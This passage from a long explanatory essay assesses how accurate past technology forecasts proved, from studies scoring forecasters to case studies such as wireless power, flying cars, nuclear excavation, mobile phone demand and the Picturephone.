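Of the 435 forecasts they verified, 152 (35%) had succeeded. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) had succeeded. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, almost the same as the 34% for ten-year forecasts, so they did not find the steep fall in accuracy at longer horizons that Fye and colleagues had found.

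The choice of documents may explain much of this disagreement. A NASA report on space that extended existing trends got 19 of its 28 verified forecasts right, while RAND's 1964 survey of experts got fewer than one in five right. Nearly all the expert forecasts in the sample came from that one survey, so the low score for experts may reflect the survey's questions or its period as much as the value of expert judgement.

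The 35% also excludes 326 of the 761 forecasts that the team had found clear enough to assess, because it could not verify them. The success rate across all 761 would have been 20% (152 forecasts) if every unverified forecast had failed, and 63% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are hard to verify may well have a different success rate from the rest.

Both studies also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which seems to conflict with the premature dates for the wireless telephone and television. But dates can be compared only for events that have happened, so the comparison omits forecasts that are still unfulfilled, including some of the most premature. Forecasts were therefore probably too early more often than the studies found.

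### How grading changes the score

Kott and Perconti reported one of the highest scores for long-range forecasts. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel, a magazine article and official studies. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, with at least four assigned to each. A technology counted as fully successful if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. The average score, including partial credit, was 0.76.

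By the same grades, 59 of the 81 statements (73%) were more than half right, and 66 (81%) were at least half right. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 statements (89%) that had pointed to a direction in which research had advanced and was still active. That measure helps someone deciding what research to fund, but it counts forecasts of weapons that nobody had finished as successes.

They also left out statements too vague to assess and removed conditions from others. A claim that something might be possible if research went well became a claim that it would be available by 2020. Some of the remaining statements nearly contradict each other. For instance, one forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another said no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms, so at least one of them was likely to be right.

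In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) describes the record of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, as neither great nor terrible. His team at Arb Research searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and hired people to help score them as right, wrong or ambiguous. By using only nonfiction, the team avoided selecting forecasts the writers were already famous for. For predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Most predictions had no clear date, and the team generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones, so the scores are a poor measure of the writers' timing.

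Even a short prediction could be hard to grade. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked him wrong, even though people first went into space in 1961. The surrounding passage discussed retirement on the moon, so the team took him to mean travel for large numbers of people.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested how closely an AI grader would agree with Arb. He gave one of Asimov's articles to an OpenAI reasoning model, o1, and had a model score the predictions on Arb's scale. Of the ten predictions that matched ones in Arb's report, seven received the same score, and the model generally graded more harshly than Arb. This is a very small test, but three disagreements in ten could change a 50% score substantially if most of them went in the same direction.

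Lenient and strict graders can disagree by much more than that. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil rate 86% of a list of 147 of his predictions as accurate, but a programmer who graded what seems to be the same list found 7% accurate. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree judged about 80% of the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* at least partly right.

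That programmer took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and none of those with enough clear predictions scored above 10%. He gave about 50% to a software engineer who had made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about his own industry over the next five to ten years. The programmer attributed the difference to detailed knowledge, which conflicts with Wise's finding about expertise. But he had chosen an engineer he remembered as accurate, and the engineer's predictions were also more modest and shorter-term.

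| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | Date within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
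| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead, 128 on technology | The same, or within a range the forecaster gave | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Working system available, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Leech | Nonfiction by three science-fiction writers | Marked right, not ambiguous or wrong | About 50%, 50% and 35% |
| Crabtree | Dozens of predictions by Wells | At least partly right | About 80% |

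Much of the gap between the 14% for dated forecasts and the 0.76 for military ones could come from different scoring rules. If a weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Under the 30% rule the forecast would fail, because the weapon came 15 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half.

### Why computing forecasts did better

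None of the reported results compares forecasts by how ready the component technologies were when the forecasts were made. Mullins recorded each forecast's method, time frame, subject, publication type, place of origin and region. Kott and Perconti judged only how ready the finished technology was at the end. Arb came closest by rating how difficult each prediction had been, from things already generally known to prescient predictions with no trend behind them. However, the raters judged difficulty decades later, and the existence of a trend doesn't show that working components existed.

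These studies therefore test the claim about components only indirectly. The most useful indirect evidence is the success of forecasts about computing and information. Albright's panel favoured them, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. In the military collection, forecasts about sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large was unlikely to arise by chance.

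The availability of components may partly explain this success. One of the military forecasts was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks a target for guided weapons. Armed forces already had both drones and laser designators in the 1990s, so someone only had to combine them. But the components also existed for many physical technologies that disappointed, such as nuclear excavation. Availability can therefore explain why computing forecasts did better only if all the important components existed more often for computing.

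Albright prefers the explanation that by 1967 the components of computers and communication systems had been getting better and cheaper for years, and they continued to do so. A steady fall in cost helps a forecaster predict when an invention will arrive as well as what it will be. Suppose that a device will sell once its main component costs a thousandth of today's price. If the price halves every two years, that will take about 20 years. If the forecaster has overestimated what people will pay, and the price must fall to a tenth of that level, it will take about seven years longer. If the price falls by only 3% a year, the same mistake adds about 76 years.

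Albright's explanation overlaps with the one about components, because a component usually has to exist before its price can fall. But they lead to different expectations for forecasts based on components that work but are not getting cheaper. If existing components are enough, those forecasts should do well, but if Albright is right, many should fail or come true late. Forecasters can also expect too much of a trend. Kurzweil relied heavily on exponential improvement in computing, and one assessment found that more than half of his 1999 predictions for 2019 were plainly false.

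Vague wording certainly helps some forecasts. "Pervasive business use of computers" does not say how many businesses or what they would do. The highly rated laser forecast listed eight possible uses and promised "multiple applications". If each use had an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least two would appear was

1 − 0.7⁸ − (8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷) ≈ 0.74,

or about 74%, while all eight had practically no chance of appearing. But vagueness cannot explain every success in communications. Satellite broadcasts to home receivers were easy to recognise, and Muehlhauser notes that this was one of the forecasts on which Albright's judges agreed most.

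Differences in the stated horizon cannot explain Albright's result either, because every item on the list had the same deadline of 2000. But some of the inventions may have been closer than others in 1967. If a computer system was five years away and a new form of transport was forty years away, the first would arrive 28 years before the deadline and the second seven years after it. Computing would then seem more predictable because its innovations were nearer, perhaps because more of their components were ready.

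### A study that could separate the explanations

Testing these explanations would require forecasts from many fields besides computing, taken from complete documents so that failed forecasts are included. As in the fairer test of Watkins's page, one group of historians would judge the state of the components using only sources from before each forecast, without considering the outcomes. They would also record whether the price of the main components had fallen steadily over the previous ten years.

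Other researchers would write down exactly what would count as success before anyone looked up the outcome. Two more groups would then grade the outcomes separately, and their rate of disagreement would give a rough measure of vagueness. The study would compare forecasts that have similar horizons and record the year each invention arrived, to distinguish inventions that came early from those that barely met their deadlines.

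The most informative comparison would divide the forecasts into four groups, according to whether the components worked and whether the relevant costs were falling. In 1967 the components of a supersonic airliner worked, since engineers were already building Concorde, but costs were not falling rapidly. For good automatic translation, computers were getting cheaper but nobody had a method that worked well. If forecasts with only working components did much better than forecasts with neither advantage, that would suggest existing components matter on their own. If they did no better, and forecasts succeeded mainly where costs were falling, the evidence would favour Albright's explanation.

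Such a study would need about 380 forecasts, 95 in each of four groups, to tell a success rate of 45% from one of 65% by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm). Because forecasters copy one another, as the wireless forecasters did, it would actually need more. Mullins's team verified 435 forecasts, but fewer than a third of them were about technology.

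Hindsight would be the hardest problem to remove. Choosing obscure technologies would help, and asking the historians afterwards to guess each outcome could show how much they already knew. They would also need bets, surveys or private letters from the time to establish what informed people expected. Without such records, the study could measure how often forecasts came true, but not how much better they were than those expectations.

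## Why are some inventions missed and some predictions never fulfilled?

A study of old forecasts can count the predictions that failed, but it leaves out the inventions that nobody predicted. Arthur C. Clarke tried to list some of these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book about the limits of technology. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces his two columns from the 1999 edition. The first has sixteen unexpected inventions and discoveries, including X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, photography, the transistor and the laser. Clarke believed that nobody had foreseen any of them long before it appeared. The second has sixteen ideas that were already hundreds or thousands of years old, including cars, flying machines, submarines and telephones, but also immortality, invisibility and telepathy.

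Seven of the sixteen ideas in Clarke's expected column clearly exist, if turning one element into another counts as transmutation. Artificial life is debatable, and so are death rays, since the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls laser weapons "rather a dubious vindication" of them. The other seven do not exist in the sense Clarke meant. People can therefore expect something for centuries even when it is not close to being invented. Everything in his unexpected column exists because he could only list surprises that had already happened.

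Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, knows of no data behind Clarke's columns. He thinks Clarke sorted the inventions by whether a brilliant person from the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would have understood them. This differs from asking whether anyone foresaw them. Electronic television would have baffled Leonardo, but Campbell Swinton outlined it in 1908, 28 years before the BBC broadcast it. How much credit he deserves depends on what other engineers expected at the time.

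Kelly suggests that people expect inventions they can compare to something familiar, and are surprised by those that use invisible forces. The wireless telephone used an invisible force, but anyone who had used a telephone could picture it.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke was especially interested in experts who had wrongly called something impossible. An expert suffers a failure of nerve when they have all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke's best example is a calculation that Professor A. W. Bickerton published in 1926. An object needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the earth, and every gram moving that fast carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories a gram, so Bickerton concluded that nobody could send a projectile to the moon.

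Clarke replied that the fuel does not have to escape, because the rocket burns most of it near the earth. By the formula he had used for his satellite, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3.3 km a second would need to weigh about 30 times as much at launch as without its fuel, not counting losses during the climb. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published that formula in Russia in 1903. A Soviet probe hit the moon in 1959.

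In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an important fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, which astronomers could then look for in starlight. Clarke thought that nobody could have imagined their instrument, the spectroscope. But Comte could have learned that Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped dark lines in sunlight by 1814, and that Henry Fox Talbot had suggested in 1826 using the lines in a flame's light to identify substances.

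Clarke's other category is just as hard to apply. He accused Simon Newcomb of a failure of nerve because "all the basic facts of aeronautics were available" when Newcomb argued against flight. But the Wrights had to correct the standard lift formula and solve an unexpected steering problem, so Newcomb's error was partly a failure of imagination. Clarke later used that term even for a British Post Office engineer who thought messenger boys made the telephone unnecessary, although the telephone already existed.

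### X-rays and the component nobody could list

In November 1895, the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was passing electricity through a vacuum tube wrapped in black card when a chemically coated screen nearby began to glow. Invisible rays from the tube were passing through the card. He found that they passed through flesh more easily than through bone, and he used them to photograph the bones of his wife's hand. His report came out at the end of December, and by February 1896 doctors in several countries were using X-rays to examine patients.

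All the equipment Röntgen used to discover X-rays was old, and the missing component was the knowledge that such rays existed. Crookes had studied similar tubes in the 1870s, and photographers had been using glass plates for decades. Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings had even made an X-ray picture by accident in Philadelphia in 1890, but did not realise what it was until they heard of Röntgen's discovery.

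People wanted to find things inside the body. In 1881 Alexander Graham Bell tried and failed to find the bullet in President James Garfield with an electrical metal detector. A forecaster in 1894 could have predicted better metal detectors, but had no reason to list penetrating rays as a missing component. By 1900 the rays had been demonstrated, and Watkins could base a prediction on them.

### Can anyone predict what people will invent?

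The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's 1957 argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. The second premise is the important one for predicting inventions. If we could work out today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

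Alasdair MacIntyre applied this reasoning to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined a Stone Age forecaster predicting that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in that time, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre limited the argument to inventions that require a radically new concept.

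Predicting that people will answer a question does not require knowing the answer. In 1889, any American could have predicted that the government would soon know the country's 1890 population, even though nobody yet knew the number. Forecasters can likewise predict that someone will fill a known technical gap without knowing how. Crookes, Campbell Swinton and Szilard each described what a missing component had to do without supplying it, and the invention each predicted later arrived.

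Even after an invention has been fully described, most of the work may remain. From the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would follow instructions on punched cards. He arguably invented the concept of a programmable computer, but nobody completed a general-purpose one until the 1940s. In a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke blames the machine tools of Babbage's time, which he thinks could not cut the gears precisely enough. That explanation is doubtful, because in 1991 London's Science Museum finished the calculating part of a simpler Babbage machine to a precision that Victorian workshops could have achieved.

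People can predict that an invention with a certain function will appear even though, as Popper and MacIntyre argued, nobody can fully describe a radically new mechanism before someone thinks of it. The thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon wrote of flying machines and of ships that needed only one man to steer them. He had none of the necessary components, and he expected the flyer to beat the air with artificial wings.

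Forecasters can also allow for surprises they cannot identify in advance. Suppose discoveries as unexpected as X-rays come at random, once every 20 years on average. The chance of at least one in a 50-year period is then 1 − e^(−50/20), or about 92%.

### Flying cars

Clarke's two kinds of failure were both ways of being too sceptical. He also wrote that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. No example could disprove this, since one can always say people did not want it enough. The rule was also a poor guide for him: according to Smus's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C. Clarke*, Clarke expected hovercraft to make highways obsolete by 1990. He later bought one and found it fun to drive but hard to steer, and he admitted that private hovercraft were noisy and used too much fuel.

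People have built flying cars, but the popular prediction that ordinary families would travel in them has failed. In 1940 the carmaker Henry Ford predicted that a combination of aeroplane and motor car was coming, and within ten years several had flown. American regulators certified Robert Fulton's Airphibian in 1950 and Molt Taylor's Aerocar, which could tow its own wings along the road, in 1956. Slovak regulators certified the AirCar, whose wings fold into its body, in 2022.

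Flying cars are difficult to build mainly because cars and aeroplanes have conflicting requirements. A car must fit into a traffic lane and protect its passengers in a crash, whereas an aeroplane needs long wings and must be as light as possible. Folding wings make the vehicle narrow enough for the road, but they add weight, and the driver still needs a runway.

A machine that takes off vertically does not need a runway, but it needs much more power if it is narrow. The least power that can hold up a weight W by pushing air down through an area A is

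√(W³ ÷ (2 × ρ × A)),

where ρ is the density of the air. If a one-tonne machine has to fit its propellers into a space 2.5 metres wide and 5 metres long, it needs at least 176 kilowatts. A helicopter of the same weight with a rotor 10 metres across needs only 70. The air below the narrow machine would also reach about 36 metres a second, as fast as the wind in a hurricane, which would make it an unpopular thing to start in a residential street.

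Lighter engines and better batteries reduce these problems, but they also improve ordinary cars and aircraft, so the flying car has to compete with two specialised machines that keep getting better. The pocket telephone faced less of this difficulty because smaller electronics improved both the telephone and the radio inside it.

### Nuclear excavation

Kahn and Wiener's forecast of nuclear excavation failed even though engineers had already dug with nuclear explosives. The US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civilian uses for these explosives, and planners hoped to dig harbours and a new canal across Central America. The explosives seemed cheap for very large jobs. In 1964 the commission expected to charge $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, which would release 200 times the energy for less than twice the price.

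In July 1962 the Sedan test detonated a 104-kiloton nuclear explosive 194 metres under the Nevada desert and threw out about 11 million tonnes of earth. In the Buggy test of 1968, five small explosives in a row dug a trench about 260 metres long. These Plowshare tests showed that nuclear explosives could dig both a crater and a short stretch of canal.

The Sedan test also spread radioactive dust over several states. Designers could reduce the fallout by getting more of the energy from fusion, but a fusion explosive still needed fission to set it off. In Alaska, where the commission wanted to blast a harbour, biologists found that lichens had absorbed fallout from earlier weapons tests. Caribou ate the lichens, and the local Inupiat ate the caribou. The villagers of Point Hope objected, and the commission shelved the harbour plan in 1962.

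The following year, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned any nuclear explosion whose radioactive debris crossed a national border. Blasting a canal through a country as narrow as Panama would almost certainly have violated it. In 1970, after studying the canal for five years, an American commission reported that nobody had yet shown that nuclear excavation was feasible, and it recommended conventional digging. Plowshare also used nuclear explosives to release natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it to the public. The programme ended in 1977 after 27 tests.

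### Long-distance wireless power

Tesla wanted his tower on Long Island to transmit power as well as messages. The chart of future inventions in Clarke's book included "wireless" energy. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* judged 39% of the chart's predictions accurate and listed wireless energy among those that had not come true.

A radio receiver needs only enough energy to detect a signal, and it can amplify that signal with its own battery. Suppose that a 1,000-watt transmitter radiates equally in all directions. At a distance of 10 km, its power has spread over a sphere of about 1.26 billion square metres, so an aerial that collects one square metre's worth receives

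1,000 ÷ 1,260,000,000 ≈ 0.0000008 watts.

A mobile phone can work with a signal several million times weaker than this. But to run a 10-watt lamp from the same aerial, the transmitter would have to send out about 12.6 billion watts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors, and nearly all of that power would miss the lamp.

Aiming the power in a beam reduces the waste, but even a beam spreads. The spot's width is about 2.44 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the transmitting dish. With 12-centimetre microwaves and a 10-metre dish, the spot is about 290 metres wide at 10 km, so the receiver must be nearly that wide to collect most of the power. In 1975 engineers at Goldstone in California recovered about 30 kilowatts a mile from the transmitter, but they used a 26-metre dish. Lasers spread much less, and in 2025 the US military research agency DARPA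 used one to deliver about 800 watts over 8.6 km, though only for 30 seconds. Clouds and fog block laser light, and a cable carries power over that distance with very little loss.

### Human hibernation

When Kahn and Wiener predicted in 1967 that people would hibernate for months or years, surgeons had been cooling patients for more than a decade so that they could stop the heart and operate on it. This may have looked like an early form of hibernation, but nobody could have extended it to months. At normal temperature the brain survives for about five minutes without blood, and the body's chemical reactions slow by a factor of roughly 2.3 for every 10°C of cooling. Cooling a patient from 37°C to 18°C therefore extends the limit to about

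5 × 2.3^1.9 ≈ 24 minutes,

which is close to what surgeons consider reasonably safe. To survive for 30 days in this way, the patient would have to slow down by a factor of 8,640. By the same rule, that would require cooling by 109°C, to −72°C, and ice would destroy the cells long before then.

Hibernating animals keep their blood circulating. A ground squirrel first lowers its metabolism, the rate at which its body uses energy, and its temperature then falls. When doctors cool a patient, the body shivers to produce heat, and below about 28°C the heart may stop beating properly. The central component of human hibernation would be a safe way to lower a person's metabolism and raise it again. In 1967 nobody had demonstrated one or knew whether the human body had the necessary mechanism.

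In 2020 a Japanese team reported that activating certain brain cells put mice into a state like hibernation and produced a similar state in rats, which do not hibernate naturally, but nobody has done this in a person.

### Signs that forecasters could have used

The clearest warning was for wireless power, because anyone in 1900 could have calculated how thinly radio waves spread. Yet Newcomb's calculation had wrongly counted against the aeroplane because he treated its speed as fixed. Anyone judging such a calculation should therefore ask which numbers engineers could change, and by how much. In the lamp example, engineers would need an improvement of more than 12 million times, which they could get only by using much larger aerials or by switching from radio waves to light.

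The fallout from nuclear excavation was also known beforehand, since Kahn and Wiener published their forecast five years after the Sedan test and four years after the treaty. But serious harm does not always stop an invention. Clarke described the car as something "which no sane society would tolerate", because it killed people on the scale of a small war, yet people kept driving. Forecasters in 1967 could have known that the canal was different, because ordinary machines could dig it without fallout and many of the people exposed to the fallout would have gained little from the canal.

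The flying car's two sets of requirements obviously conflicted once the Aerocar's driver had to tow its wings. This was a weaker warning, because the mobile telephone had also faced conflicting requirements, a light handset and a strong transmitter, until engineers put the towers closer together. Nobody has found a similar change to roads or airports that would resolve the flying car's conflict, but a forecaster in 1950 could not have ruled one out. All these warnings are also easier to notice now that the outcomes are known.

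In 1967, nothing known about human hibernation could have distinguished it from an invention that would later succeed. It lacked its central component, a safe way to make people hibernate, which nobody has found since. But the nuclear chain reaction also lacked its central component until physicists discovered fission. Fermi reportedly put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and the same estimate would have been reasonable for human hibernation.

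## What do components not reveal about demand and use?

By 1980 engineers had demonstrated every main component of the cellular telephone. Motorola had made calls from a handset in 1973, and AT&T had been testing a ten-cell system near Chicago since 1978. Anyone who followed the industry could see that mobile telephones were coming, but it was much harder to predict how many people would buy them. The two companies that knew the technology best each misjudged that number by a factor of about a hundred.

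### How many people would want a mobile phone?

The best-known forecast was that the United States would have 900,000 cellular subscribers by 2000. AT&T commissioned it from McKinsey in 1980, according to American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025), a reissue of an article from about 2006 that cites no source. Sisodia, a business professor writing in about 1994, credited the number to AT&T's Bell Labs. *McCaw/AT&T History* traces it to projections that AT&T filed with the FCC, where the cable-television owner Craig McCaw found them in 1981. All three accounts could be true if McKinsey did the work and AT&T adopted it, but none identifies a surviving document.

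American Heritage gives the actual number for 2000 as 109 million, about 120 times the forecast. This is probably a year-end count, since the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* gives 86 million for the end of 1999.

Motorola's forecast is easier to trace, because a trade magazine printed it in November 1980. Time's *Motorola had no idea where the phone market would be in 2000* reports that the company projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets, though it is unclear whether this meant sales or subscribers. Time compares this ten-market figure with the 109 million users in the whole country, which exaggerates the error. If the ten markets had a quarter of those users, or about 27 million, Motorola's forecast was too low by a factor of about 130.

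In 1980 the country had about 120,000 mobile phones, so forecasters had some reason to expect only 900,000 by 2000. Reaching that number required growth of about 11% a year for twenty years, which may well have seemed generous, but the actual rate was about 41%.

The 120,000 phones were a poor measure of demand because a shortage of channels limited how many people could have one. New York had 12 channels and about 700 customers, and at least 25,000 people across the country were on waiting lists. Even the waiting lists included only people willing to pay the old prices. Carriers' revenue per subscriber fell from roughly $1,000 in 1985 to about $500 in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, and handsets also became much cheaper. A forecaster who knew every component of the telephone would still have had to guess how far prices would fall and how many people would buy at each price.

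Forecasts of cellular subscribers improved once there were actual sales to draw on, but they remained too low. In 1984 a marketing director predicted more than 2 million subscribers by the end of the century, which RCR Wireless says seemed boastful at the time. A forecast made in 1990, after seven years of commercial service, was 56 to 67 million, a little over half the actual number. *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (RCR Wireless, 1999) recalls that analysts in 1993 joked about the early forecasts while making new ones that were also too low. They expected 25 million subscribers by 1997, but Anderson told Congress in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* (1995) that the country had passed that number by February 1995.

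Forecasters could also have asked the public. In a 1991 survey, AT&T found that more than half of American households would be interested in a personal communications service, such as a pocket telephone, if such services had already been widely available for ten years. That was far closer to what happened, but respondents could express interest without buying anything, and AT&T had asked them to assume the success that forecasters were trying to predict.

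*American Heritage* blames the low forecast for AT&T's decision to give its cellular licences to the regional telephone companies when it broke up in 1984. But Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the story "urban legend" and suggests that AT&T was preparing for competition elsewhere or believed the government would not let it keep the licences. McCaw saw the same forecast of 900,000 as a reason to invest. He bought licences when they cost about $4.50 per resident of the area, and by 1989 he was paying $350 per resident. AT&T bought his company in 1994 for $11.5 billion.

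The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that the main difficulty is knowing what people will want to do with a device. He counts wireless telephony among the surprise successes.

### From private messages to broadcasting

Radio's inventors misjudged how people would use it as well as how many would want it. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explains in *Trying to predict the impact of tomorrow's inventions* that Marconi expected his customers to be steamship companies, navies and newspapers. These customers wanted to send messages to one particular receiver, so a signal that anyone could pick up was a defect. Crookes and Sloss had both treated this openness as a problem for engineers to solve.

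In 1920 Frank Conrad, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse, was playing records over an amateur station near Pittsburgh, and a local department store advertised receivers for listening to him. Westinghouse opened its own station that November to give people a reason to buy its receivers. The spread of the signal was now an advantage, because one transmitter could serve any number of people with receivers.

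Rosenberg's account is more accurate for Marconi than for others, since Budapest's spoken newspaper and Tesla's planned wireless service were both meant for large audiences. But the components did not show who would pay for broadcasting, because broadcasters could not easily charge listeners. Westinghouse made its money by selling receivers, and in 1922 AT&T's New York station began selling airtime to advertisers.

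Lawyers at Bell Labs made a similar mistake about the laser. Rosenberg says they hesitated to patent it because they thought it had no possible relevance to telephones. The best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once in 1966, while the first one to use lasers and optical fibre carried 40,000 in 1988. The lawyers could not have foreseen this use from the laser alone, because nobody made glass fibre clear enough for long-distance calls until 1970.

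### The Picturephone

People had been predicting the picture telephone for decades when AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It also opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. In July 1970, AT&T began commercial service in Pittsburgh with 38 sets at eight companies. Each set cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of picture calls, plus 25 cents for each additional minute.

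AT&T had hoped for 100,000 Picturephone sets by 1975. In Chicago it charged about half as much as in Pittsburgh, but the number of sets there peaked at about 450 in 1973 and then fell. The Picturephone worked, so a forecaster who had checked only its components would have predicted the invention correctly but wrongly expected it to sell.

One reason was that a Picturephone could send pictures only to another Picturephone. The United States had about 120 million telephones in 1970. Even if AT&T had reached its target, only one telephone in 1,200 could have received a picture, though businesses that often called each other could have bought sets together. The first cellular subscribers did not have this problem because they could call any ordinary telephone.

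The price also could not fall much, because over long distances one picture call took up as much capacity as nearly a hundred voice calls. The higher price added a small black-and-white picture to a voice call, and some callers disliked being seen.

### The newspaper by radio

A buyer pays the full price of a new device but gains only its advantage over the best existing alternative. In 1947, the sociologist William Ogburn applied this kind of reasoning to a machine that received a newspaper by radio and printed it in the home. The idea had already been tried by the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, which began sending an experimental edition this way in 1938.

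In the passage reprinted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn began with the cheaper substitute, a newspaper printed centrally and delivered by mail or messenger. Farmers might want the machine because their newspapers arrived late, but only those with electricity were likely to buy it. Many of them might prefer to spend the money on another invention, and they could already hear the news on the radio for less. Each of these considerations reduced the number of likely buyers, and none concerned how well the machine worked. Ogburn did not claim to know how much it would be used, and it never became a common household device.

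This method requires knowing which things are substitutes. Odlyzko points out that passengers and goods needed horses to reach railway stations, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, though many people had expected railways to replace them. Communications and travel have also grown together for about two centuries, even though many well-informed people have expected better communications to reduce travel.

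### RAND's survey of 1964

A survey by RAND, an American research organisation that worked closely with the military, again listed the newspaper printed at home among future inventions. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This was meant to keep forceful or famous participants from swaying the rest.

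The researchers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each panel went through four rounds about two months apart. For many of the inventions, Gordon and Helmer estimated the year by which each expert thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. They reported the median year and the range that contained the middle half of the answers.

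| Forecast | Median year | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In service in 1969 |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Broadly right, except for some small aircraft |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station yet |
| Machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
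| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Doctors reported a lasting success in 2000 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Has not happened |

The experts also expected a permanent base on the moon by 1984. These few examples make the survey look more accurate than it did in Mullins's count, where fewer than one in five of its predictions were correct.

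The experts' answers moved closer together without necessarily becoming more accurate. For the IQ machine, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third round. Gordon and Helmer then clarified the question, and the range shrank to 1984–2000 in the fourth round. The new range left out the decade when machines began to do well on IQ tests. Across the repeated questions, the final range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original.

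In *Asking the wrong questions*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans concludes that the panel's automation forecasts put problems now known to be hard decades before problems now known to be easy. The panel expected automatic diagnosis, household robots, machine translation and radar for the blind by about 1990, but thought that sending a newspaper to the home by facsimile might take until 2020.

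This may be unfair to the experts about the newspaper. They were estimating when people would have newspapers printed at home, and a late date could mean they expected little demand, as Ogburn had. Similarly, some of those who put centralised wiretapping far in the future may have hoped society would not allow it. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous. Some were only about feasibility and others were about widespread use, so the order of the dates does not show which problems the experts thought were technically hardest.

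### Why lists of parts suggest single devices

Evans's larger criticism is that the panel missed general-purpose computing, the internet and the mobile phone. The experts may have missed mobile phones partly because none of the six panels was about communications. The science panel did foresee a central store of data that many people could search, and its place on the list implies a date between 1975 and 1983. But the experts pictured one large facility for a particular purpose, alongside separate machines for teaching, translating, diagnosing illness and printing the news.

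The experts already had the main component, the general-purpose computer. Businesses were using such computers, and in April 1964 IBM announced a whole family of them. Evans thinks the experts did not understand that computers and software would become a platform, a common base on which people could build other things.

Forecasting from components makes this mistake easy. A forecaster starts with a job people want done, lists the parts that would do it and imagines a machine made from them. Ten jobs then lead to ten machines, each of which has to be worth its price on its own. Suppose a household values each job at $60 and each machine costs $200. The household will buy none of them, and all ten forecasts of low demand will be right. But a single computer that does all ten jobs is worth $600 to the household, which will buy it if it costs $500. The household will then buy software for an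 eleventh job worth only $5 to it, if the software costs less than that.

People who would never have rented a Picturephone later began to make video calls on cheap computers and telephones with cameras. They had bought these devices for other reasons, and the calls added little or no extra cost. They also used these devices to read the news.

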